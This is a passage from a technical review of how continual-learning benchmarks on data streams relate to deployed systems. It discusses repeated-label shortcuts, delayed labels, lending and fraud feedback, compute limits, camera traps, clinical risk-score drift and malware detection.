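On CLOC, the transformer that Bornschein and colleagues tested was about three times as accurate when it had both the image and recent examples as when it had only past labels or only the image. If a new photograph resembles one taken in Lisbon ten minutes earlier, there is good reason to answer "Lisbon". The transformer also kept learning over the long run. When they froze its weights and let it rely only on recent examples, it did worse than a copy that continued to train, even if they waited until after 10 million images to freeze it. Hammoud and colleagues therefore go too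 far when they call all the correlation between labels "spurious".

Whether it is a shortcut depends first on when the labels arrive. Near-future accuracy is the same as test-then-train accuracy with labels delayed by $S$ examples, so the better score for an application is the one whose delay matches the application's own. For example, a market publishes its prices promptly, while a photo site that guesses where a picture was taken may never receive the correct location.

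Almeida and colleagues describe an extreme case, a set of 619,466 images of parking spaces that a model must classify as free or occupied. In test-then-train evaluation, the model receives each image's correct label before it classifies the next image, and simply repeating the last label scores 99.96%. A Hoeffding tree scores 94.2%, and adding the drift detector DDM raises it to 99.9%. A real car park would not have these labels, because someone would have to check each space by hand before the camera classified the next one. Under the dataset's original rules, a model gets 100 labelled images from the previous day and must then classify all of the current day's images. The tree scores 86.4% under those rules and 86.7% with DDM, so nearly all of the detector's benefit depended on getting a label after every image.

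The source of the order also matters. Repetition is natural in readings from cameras, wearable sensors and power meters. It is much weaker among visitors to a website, who arrive from different places for different reasons. In Covertype, the repetition comes from the route someone took across a map, and in Poker-hand it comes from an unexplained edit to the dataset.

The baseline is wrong every time the label changes. This happens about 6,650 times on Electricity, and those may be the moments a trader cares about most. On a well-known set of network intrusions, the baseline is right 99.9% of the time because attacks come in long bursts, but it misses the first connection of every attack. Reporting accuracy separately for examples whose label differs from the previous one would show these errors.

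### Do recent papers report the baseline?

*The Window Dilemma* (2026) uses a sensible control, classifiers that take no account of drift, and finds that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it is drift-aware. This agrees with Almeida and colleagues' result for Leveraging Bagging on Electricity. Near-future accuracy is also now a standard option, and *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), a survey, lists it among the measures for online learning.

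Electricity is still widely used. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) compares alarm thresholds on it. *AIBL* (2026) uses it to test online adaptation but does not measure recovery times, since the dataset has no marked drift points. Its procedure reveals every true label before the next prediction, so the 85.3% baseline fully applies.

*Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports that its model's error rate on Electricity settles at about 0.146, without the sudden jumps that an earlier study found, and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain the difference. But simply repeating the last label gives an error rate of 0.147, so the model's error rate is not evidence that it adapts, although it may well do so.

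Other researchers have started to build streams that test whether a model can use the past. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks lack the necessary correlations over time, by which it means richer dependence than the repeated labels in Electricity. *MAcPNN* (2026), for example, takes weather and air-quality records, defines labels by how a measurement relates to its previous 5 or 10 values, and changes the rule from one concept to the next. A model has to learn how the label depends on past values and notice when that changes. Both papers also use artificial points that move by a random walk and are labelled using a boundary. In the simplest form of such a stream, small steps usually leave a point on the same side, so repeating the last label would be a strong baseline there too.

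## What can these benchmarks show about deployed systems?

Replaying a dataset differs from running a system in five ways. One is that a running system may get labels late or not at all. For example, a photo site may never receive data on where its pictures were taken.

| | Usual replay | System in use |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Arrive after every prediction | Arrive days or months later, or never |
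| Computing | The next example waits until training ends | New cases keep coming during training |
| Old data | Often limited to a small memory | Usually cheap to keep, unless privacy rules forbid it |
| Recorded cases | Those that passed the collectors' filters | Everything that arrives, often with labels for only some |
| Effect of decisions | None, because the next example is already fixed | Can change who comes next and what they do |

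How much these differences matter depends on the application. A weather service learns the outcome of each forecast promptly, and its forecasts do not change the weather. But a lender differs from the usual replay in almost every row of the table.

### Decisions that change the data

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them would default. A model rejects 150 applicants, including 60 of the future defaulters. The bank lends to the other 850, and 40 of them default. Over all applicants, the model is right 87% of the time and catches 60% of the defaulters. But the bank only learns whether the 850 borrowers repaid. On those loans the model's accuracy is 95%, and it seems to have caught no defaulters, because it approved everyone whose outcome is known.

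*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* calls this decision-dependent censoring and also considers a random audit. If the bank lends to a random tenth of the rejected applicants, it can expect 6 defaults and 9 repayments. Multiplying these by ten gives the true figures of 60 and 90, but with only 15 loans, the estimate of 60 would typically be off by about 18. The bank also has to bear the extra defaults. The framework also fills in unknown outcomes with the model's own probabilities, after calibrating them on known outcomes. Without an audit, no rejected applicant has a known outcome, so nobody can check the calibration for the applicants whose outcomes are being filled in.

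A replay of the bank's old records has the same gap. The records contain no outcomes for applicants the old model rejected, so if a new model approves some of them, the test can't score those decisions.

Fraud detection adds a further problem because fraudsters react to the system. Suppose a bank's records contain 100 frauds with stolen cards and 20 account takeovers every month. A new model blocks 90% of the card frauds and 20% of the takeovers. On the recorded data, it stops 94 of 120 frauds each month, or 78%. In use, fraudsters would notice that stolen cards usually fail. If enough of them switched to make it 20 card frauds and 100 takeovers, the model would stop only 38 of 120, or 32%.

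A recorded stream of card payments cannot show how thieves would respond to a model's decisions, because it contains the same frauds whatever the model blocks. In a replay, every model faces the same next distribution, $P_{t+1}(X,Y)$. In deployment, the next distribution is $P_{t+1}(X,Y \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)$, where $a_1,\dots,a_t$ are the model's decisions so far. Models that make different decisions therefore produce different histories, and a recording contains at most one. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes continual learning as two interacting processes, one producing the learner's actions and the other producing the next observation. A replay fixes the second process in advance. A simulation could let the thieves respond, but its builder would have to choose how, and the result would depend on that choice.

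The other differences are easier to study with recorded data. Researchers have changed the assumptions about computing, storage and labels one at a time.

### New data arrive during training

In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when new data keep arriving while a model trains. They used CLOC, the stream of photographs in which a model must name the region where each was taken. At each step 128 images arrive, the current model predicts their regions, and then the labels arrive. Experience replay, the method that needs the least computing, trains on these images plus 128 stored ones and finishes before the next batch. A method that needs $k$ times as much computing as experience replay can train on only one batch in $k$, and its old version keeps predicting in the meantime.

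| Method | Computing per update | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE, which treats new and stored images differently in the loss | 1 | 19.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| RWalk, which limits changes to important weights | 2 | 16.1 |
| MIR, which selects the stored images to replay | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS, which trains three copies to set the learning rate | 3 | 13.6 |
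| GSS, which selects a diverse set of images to store | 6 | 9.1 |

A slow method might do worse because its model is out of date or because it trains on fewer images. To check, Ghunaim and colleagues gave experience replay the same delay as each competitor and used the time for extra updates on the same images. Replay still outperformed them, but by at most 3.5 points. GSS trails ordinary replay by 11 points, so the skipped batches account for most of that gap.

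On a slower stream that let every method train on every batch, RWalk beat ordinary replay. But replay had used only half as much computation as RWalk, and it won again when given extra updates to make up the difference. With equal computation, replay also beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5.

The speed of the fast stream is an assumption. According to Hammoud and colleagues' figures for CLOC, 128 of its photographs arrived about every 12 minutes on average, long enough for any of these methods to finish an update. The test represents a much busier service, and Ghunaim and colleagues have in mind something like Twitter, with 350,000 posts a minute. A method that skips batches on CLOC also misses the latest labels, which help to predict the next ones, so part of the penalty may come from losing that shortcut.

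Newer work reduces the computation needed to keep up with a stream. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier that takes very little computation to update with slower, periodic training of the network underneath it. The classifier needs only running totals of the image features that the network already computes to make predictions. On a 100-class version of CLEAR, experience replay's online accuracy fell from 73.1% to 52.2% when the computing budget was cut to a third and it could train on only one batch in six. DuoCL's accuracy stayed at about 84% with either budget.

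That stability suggests the slow part adds little on CLEAR, where features from a pretrained network already suit the photographs. It added more on a stream of small images that became noisy and then lost contrast, where DuoCL scored 3.6 to 4.0 points higher than the lightweight classifier alone.

### Storage is cheap and computing is not

Many continual-learning tests let a method keep only a few hundred or a few thousand old examples. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue that tests should limit computation rather than storage. By their estimate, storing the whole CLEAR benchmark in the cloud costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. They therefore let every method keep all old examples and limited how much it could train at each step.

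The experiments used three stream orders, each divided into 20 steps. Two contain 1.2 million images from 1,000 classes, shuffled in one and presented class by class in the other. In both, the model must also remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes it already knows. The third is Continual Google Landmarks in upload order. In most steps, the budget allowed a model to train on roughly a quarter to a half of its stored data. The baseline draws stored examples equally from each class. Its main competitors use distillation, which trains the model to keep its earlier outputs. Distillation needs an extra pass through the old network, so it gets two thirds as many updates within the same budget.

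| Stream order | Baseline (%) | Best-known form of distillation shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Class by class | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| By upload time | 35.7 | 26.4 |

These scores are averages over the 20 steps. The baseline's lead is largest in the time-ordered stream, but that stream also has different images and a quarter of the updates per step, so the order may not be the reason. The computing budget matters, since the final gap on the landmarks was 11.4 points with 40 updates per step and 3.9 points with 400. The scores also can't show which order is harder, because the early tests in the class-by-class stream cover only the classes seen so far, which raises its average.

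Methods that spent half of their compute budget choosing informative examples did worse than random choice. Keeping old data still mattered, since a version trained only on the latest data forgot the ImageNet classes. Prabhu and colleagues therefore support using old data but question compute-heavy ways of doing so. *To Retain or to Adapt?* notes, however, that with limited resources it may be better to forget data that no longer predict the future.

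### Labels arrive late

In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, the model must predict labels for new images immediately at each step, when it also receives the labels for the images from $d$ steps earlier. The basic method ignores unlabelled images and trains on the latest labelled batch and stored examples. The next table shows how many points of online accuracy this method lost because of the delay on four time-ordered streams.

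| Stream | Lost at 10 steps | Lost at 100 steps | Share recovered by matching, 10 steps | Share recovered, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 4.5 | 8.6 | 33% | 16% |
| Google landmarks | 7.8 | 9.3 | 100% | 87% |
| Satellite images | 2.5 to 2.8 | 4.4 to 7.4 | 140% | 45% |
| Yearbook | 5 | 34 | 1% | 0% |

(The paper gives inconsistent losses for the satellite images.)

A step is a batch of images, so a delay of the same number of steps can cover very different lengths of time on different datasets. On CLOC, 10 steps are about two hours of uploads. Places change little in that time, so most of that loss probably comes from missing the bursts of identical labels. On Yearbook, 100 steps are a third of a stream that runs from 1930 to 2013. Men's hair changed a great deal in the 1970s, and a model with labels from long before could not have learned this. The paper attributes the losses mainly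 to a changing distribution and mentions the bursts as a complementary explanation, but the bursts probably matter more on CLOC.

The last two columns show results for a remedy called Importance Weighted Memory Sampling. It predicts the class of each new image, looks for stored images with that label and similar features, and trains on those instead of the latest labelled batch. On the satellite images with a short delay, it beat the basic method run without any delay. On the landmarks, replacing the outdated batch with randomly chosen stored images also helped considerably, so some of the gain comes from dropping that batch. On Yearbook, the matching had almost no effect, probably because the memory contained nothing like the new portraits.

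Twelve other methods learned directly from the unlabelled images. With the same amount of compute, they generally did worse than the basic method, although a few gained up to about 2 points on Yearbook. More training on the old labels recovered only part of the lost performance.

When labels arrive late, the evaluator must also choose which prediction to score. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps unlabelled examples in a queue and scores the prediction made when each example arrived. The paper notes that the model may learn enough during the wait to correct that prediction. A later correction would help a bank that can still recall a payment the next day, but not one that must decide whether to approve it within a second.

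Late labels make it harder even to notice a problem with a rare class. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and labels arrive at once, a window of 500 payments has a $0.99^{500} = 0.7\%$ chance of containing no confirmed fraud. If labels take 400 payments to arrive, only 100 payments in the window have labels, and the chance rises to $0.99^{100} = 37\%$. Without confirmed fraud, nobody can measure what share of fraud the model catches. These calculations assume that frauds are independent, and such gaps are more common when frauds come in bursts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* reports a simulation in which a class that made up about 8% of a stream was missing from 58% of windows of 60 examples, where independence predicts less than 1%.

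### Camera traps

A replay matches real use relatively well for wildlife cameras that photograph passing animals. Labels can arrive before the next update, ecologists keep their old pictures, and animals do not change their behaviour because of how a computer classified them. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 546 such cameras in 17 public datasets. Each camera has more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months.

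One benchmark of wildlife camera images divides each camera's record into 30-day intervals and merges those with fewer than 200 images into their neighbours. At every update, the model trains on all the labelled training images from that camera so far, and is then tested on the next interval. This would be the best case in most continual-learning tests, because the model keeps access to all earlier training images. A limited memory therefore cannot explain poor results. The score is the mean of the accuracies for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

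Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images that can name more than 800,000 species. Without training on the individual cameras, it was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. If its pretraining included pictures from some of these cameras, its results there would be too high. They chose 20 cameras across the range of accuracy for closer study.

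| Training | Average accuracy at 20 cameras (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond BioCLIP 2's pretraining | 75.8 |
| Ordinary training on the whole past | 53.2 |
| Improved training on the whole past | 82.2 |
| Improved training on all intervals, including later ones | 90.4 |

Ordinary updating made the model worse at all 20 cameras. Drift explains part of this, because the vegetation, the light and the mix of animals change from month to month, but it can't explain all of it. When Jeon and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way on images from every interval, including those used for testing, it still did worse at 214 of the 546 cameras than the model with no on-site training. The two most common species make up about 71% of a camera's images on average, and the model learned to favour them.

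The improved training corrects for this imbalance in the loss and updates only a small set of added weights. In a comparison using all intervals, either change alone made almost no difference, but the two together raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.3%. In the streaming test, the two together scored 29 points higher than ordinary updating. A benchmark that tested only ordinary updating would have made camera-trap drift look far more damaging than it is.

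The remaining 8-point gap to the model trained on all intervals is also an imperfect measure of drift, because that model had more data as well as later data. The benefit of updating was concentrated at the eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 was initially weakest. The improved training gained 16 points on average at those cameras but nothing on average at the other twelve, and it did worse than BioCLIP 2 at five of the twelve.

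#### Which animals count

The filters also matter. The benchmark keeps only images with a single species and a confidently detected animal, gives the model the set of species that live near each camera, and leaves out any species with fewer than 10 images in an interval. Jeon and colleagues relaxed two of these rules at ten randomly chosen cameras.

| Model | Usual rules | Choice among all 1,096 species | Rare species included |
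|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without updates | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| Updated on the whole past | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| Trained on all intervals | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

Updating the model gains 39 points if nobody knows in advance which animals to expect, but almost nothing if rare species matter, and in that case training on all intervals is harmful. An ecologist looking for an endangered animal would therefore draw a different conclusion from one counting deer, even with the same camera and the same drift.

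#### When to update

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether they could predict when an update would help. They collected cases from 80 cameras, half in which updating improved accuracy on the next interval and half in which it did not. One rule updated the model when its confidence was low, and another when new images looked unlike earlier ones. The rules were right 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. Always choosing correctly would have given a model accuracy of 87.8%, against 77.4% for random choices.

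Part of that 10-point advantage is probably hindsight, because the correct choice is defined as whichever model scored higher on the test images. Even if two models were equally good, picking the higher scorer each time would produce an advantage by chance. Some proposed corrections have the same problem. On 50 further cameras, choosing the best adjustment for each camera raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, almost as high as training on all intervals, but the choice used labels from the future.

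### Systems followed over time

A replay can be checked against records of what happened to deployed systems, though such records are scarce. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the chance that a patient will go to hospital or die within 90 days. The agency calculates it for more than five million patients. The score's developers fitted it to records from 2016, and the agency began using this version in January 2019. The researchers analyzed 27.8 million yearly observations and counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk.

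| Score from December | Patients with the outcome | Share of them in the high-risk group | High-risk patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48% | 18.2% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48% | 14.2% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the precision in the last column had fallen by 4 points, which they estimate meant about 18,000 more false alarms. They link the change to the pandemic, when patients' use of hospitals and telehealth shifted.

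The score still ranked patients about as well as before, however. It always flags about a tenth of them, so its precision is roughly its recall (the share of outcomes it flags) times the outcome rate, divided by 0.10. Recall hardly changed, so if the outcome rate had stayed at 3.76%, precision in 2020 would have been about 18.0%. The lower outcome rate may be why precision fell just as much when Kolla and colleagues refitted the score without the variables that had shifted.

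The largest one-year fall came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, which neither of the study's two shorter periods spans. The outcomes for the later scores run only to March 2020, so most of that window came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. That winter was also the first after the agency began to use the score. Outcomes fell by 24% among patients below the high-risk threshold and by only 15% among those above it. If good care had kept high-risk patients out of hospital and made correct warnings look false, outcomes would have fallen more among those above the threshold.

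Even this study is partly a replay, because Kolla and colleagues recalculated every score with the original formula. But the outcomes are real, and from 2019 onward they come from hospitals that were using the score.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a live test of a model that predicts death after surgery. The model separated survivors from non-survivors slightly but significantly less well than in its original test, though its performance remained high. The patients also differed, since the original data included outpatients and the live test covered only inpatients. Clinicians sometimes acted on the model's warnings, and if they saved a patient, the record would show a false alarm.

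These two systems maintained their performance better than models did on the hospital tasks in Wild-Time, but Wild-Time includes only datasets on which performance clearly declines. A benchmark could have shown that precision depends on how common the outcome is, but not when the outcome rate would fall.

#### Malware detectors

Malware changes partly because its writers try to avoid detection, so its detectors should decay faster. *LAMDA* (2025), a long record of Android apps, tests four kinds of detector on apps from progressively later years. Their F1 scores fall over time while the false-alarm rate stays low and stable, so the drop comes from missed malware. The same detectors show only modest changes between years on API Graph, an older collection. *LAMDA* presents its stronger drift as a sign of greater realism, but a collection can have more or less drift than a detector would face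 in real use.

The share of malware in a test also affects the result. *DRMD* (2025) lists three conditions for a fair test: the training samples must be older than the test samples, all test samples must come from the same period, and malware must be as common as in the real world. For example, if a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs, 99% of its alarms are correct when half of the test programs are malware, but fewer than half are correct when only 1% are malware.

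Many malware detectors learn from recordings of how programs behave in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious software. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that these detectors did far worse on recordings from users' own machines, whichever sandbox and type of model the researchers used. The loss appears on the first day because the same program behaves differently in a sandbox and on a user's machine, so ordering sandbox recordings by date would not have revealed it. *EXE-Bench* (2026) adds that users' computers often lack the hardware that detectors need to make many predictions at once. Its single ranking combines a detector's initial performance, performance over time, resistance to attacks and speed.

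### Using a recorded history to make a decision

A recording can show that a method fails under a specified change. A detector that monitors only inputs will miss a swap of labels in a factory just as it did in a benchmark. A recording can also show that one method beat another on a particular history, under particular rules for access to labels and computation. Both findings help in choosing what to try, but the second can depend heavily on the rules. RWalk beat replay when it could use twice as much computation and lost when it could not.

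Estimating how often drift occurs requires a sample of systems chosen without regard to whether they drift, including stable ones such as the veterans' score from 2016 to 2018.

When to retrain depends on the costs and on how often an update helps. In the camera study, a helpful update raised accuracy by 25 points on average, from 64.6% to 89.6%, and a harmful one lowered it by 21, from 86.2% to 65.3%. Leaving aside the cost of labels, always updating is therefore worthwhile if more than $20.9/(25.0+20.9) = 46\%$ of updates help. The study doesn't show whether that is true at any given site, because Jeon and colleagues selected equal numbers of helpful and harmful updates. An ecologist would have to estimate the share of helpful updates from earlier intervals at the same camera.

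Retraining is easier to schedule if it seldom does harm. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) grouped Android malware by similarity and retrained a classifier only when the groups changed markedly. Its accuracy was generally within 1% of that of a classifier retrained at regular intervals, with much less training, and far higher than that of one never retrained. The main risk in their data was retraining too seldom, but at many cameras an update could also make the model worse, so a retraining rule that works in one setting may be useless in the other.

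The owners of a new system can estimate how it will perform by first running it beside the old one without acting on its predictions. This tests it on current cases, with real delays and hardware, and the outcomes can't have been in a pretrained model's training data. But thieves and borrowers can't react to predictions that nobody acts on, and the bank still doesn't learn whether the applicants its old system rejects would have repaid. To measure those effects, the owners have to let the new system make some of the decisions, preferably in randomly chosen branches or regions, so that they can compare the results with those elsewhere.
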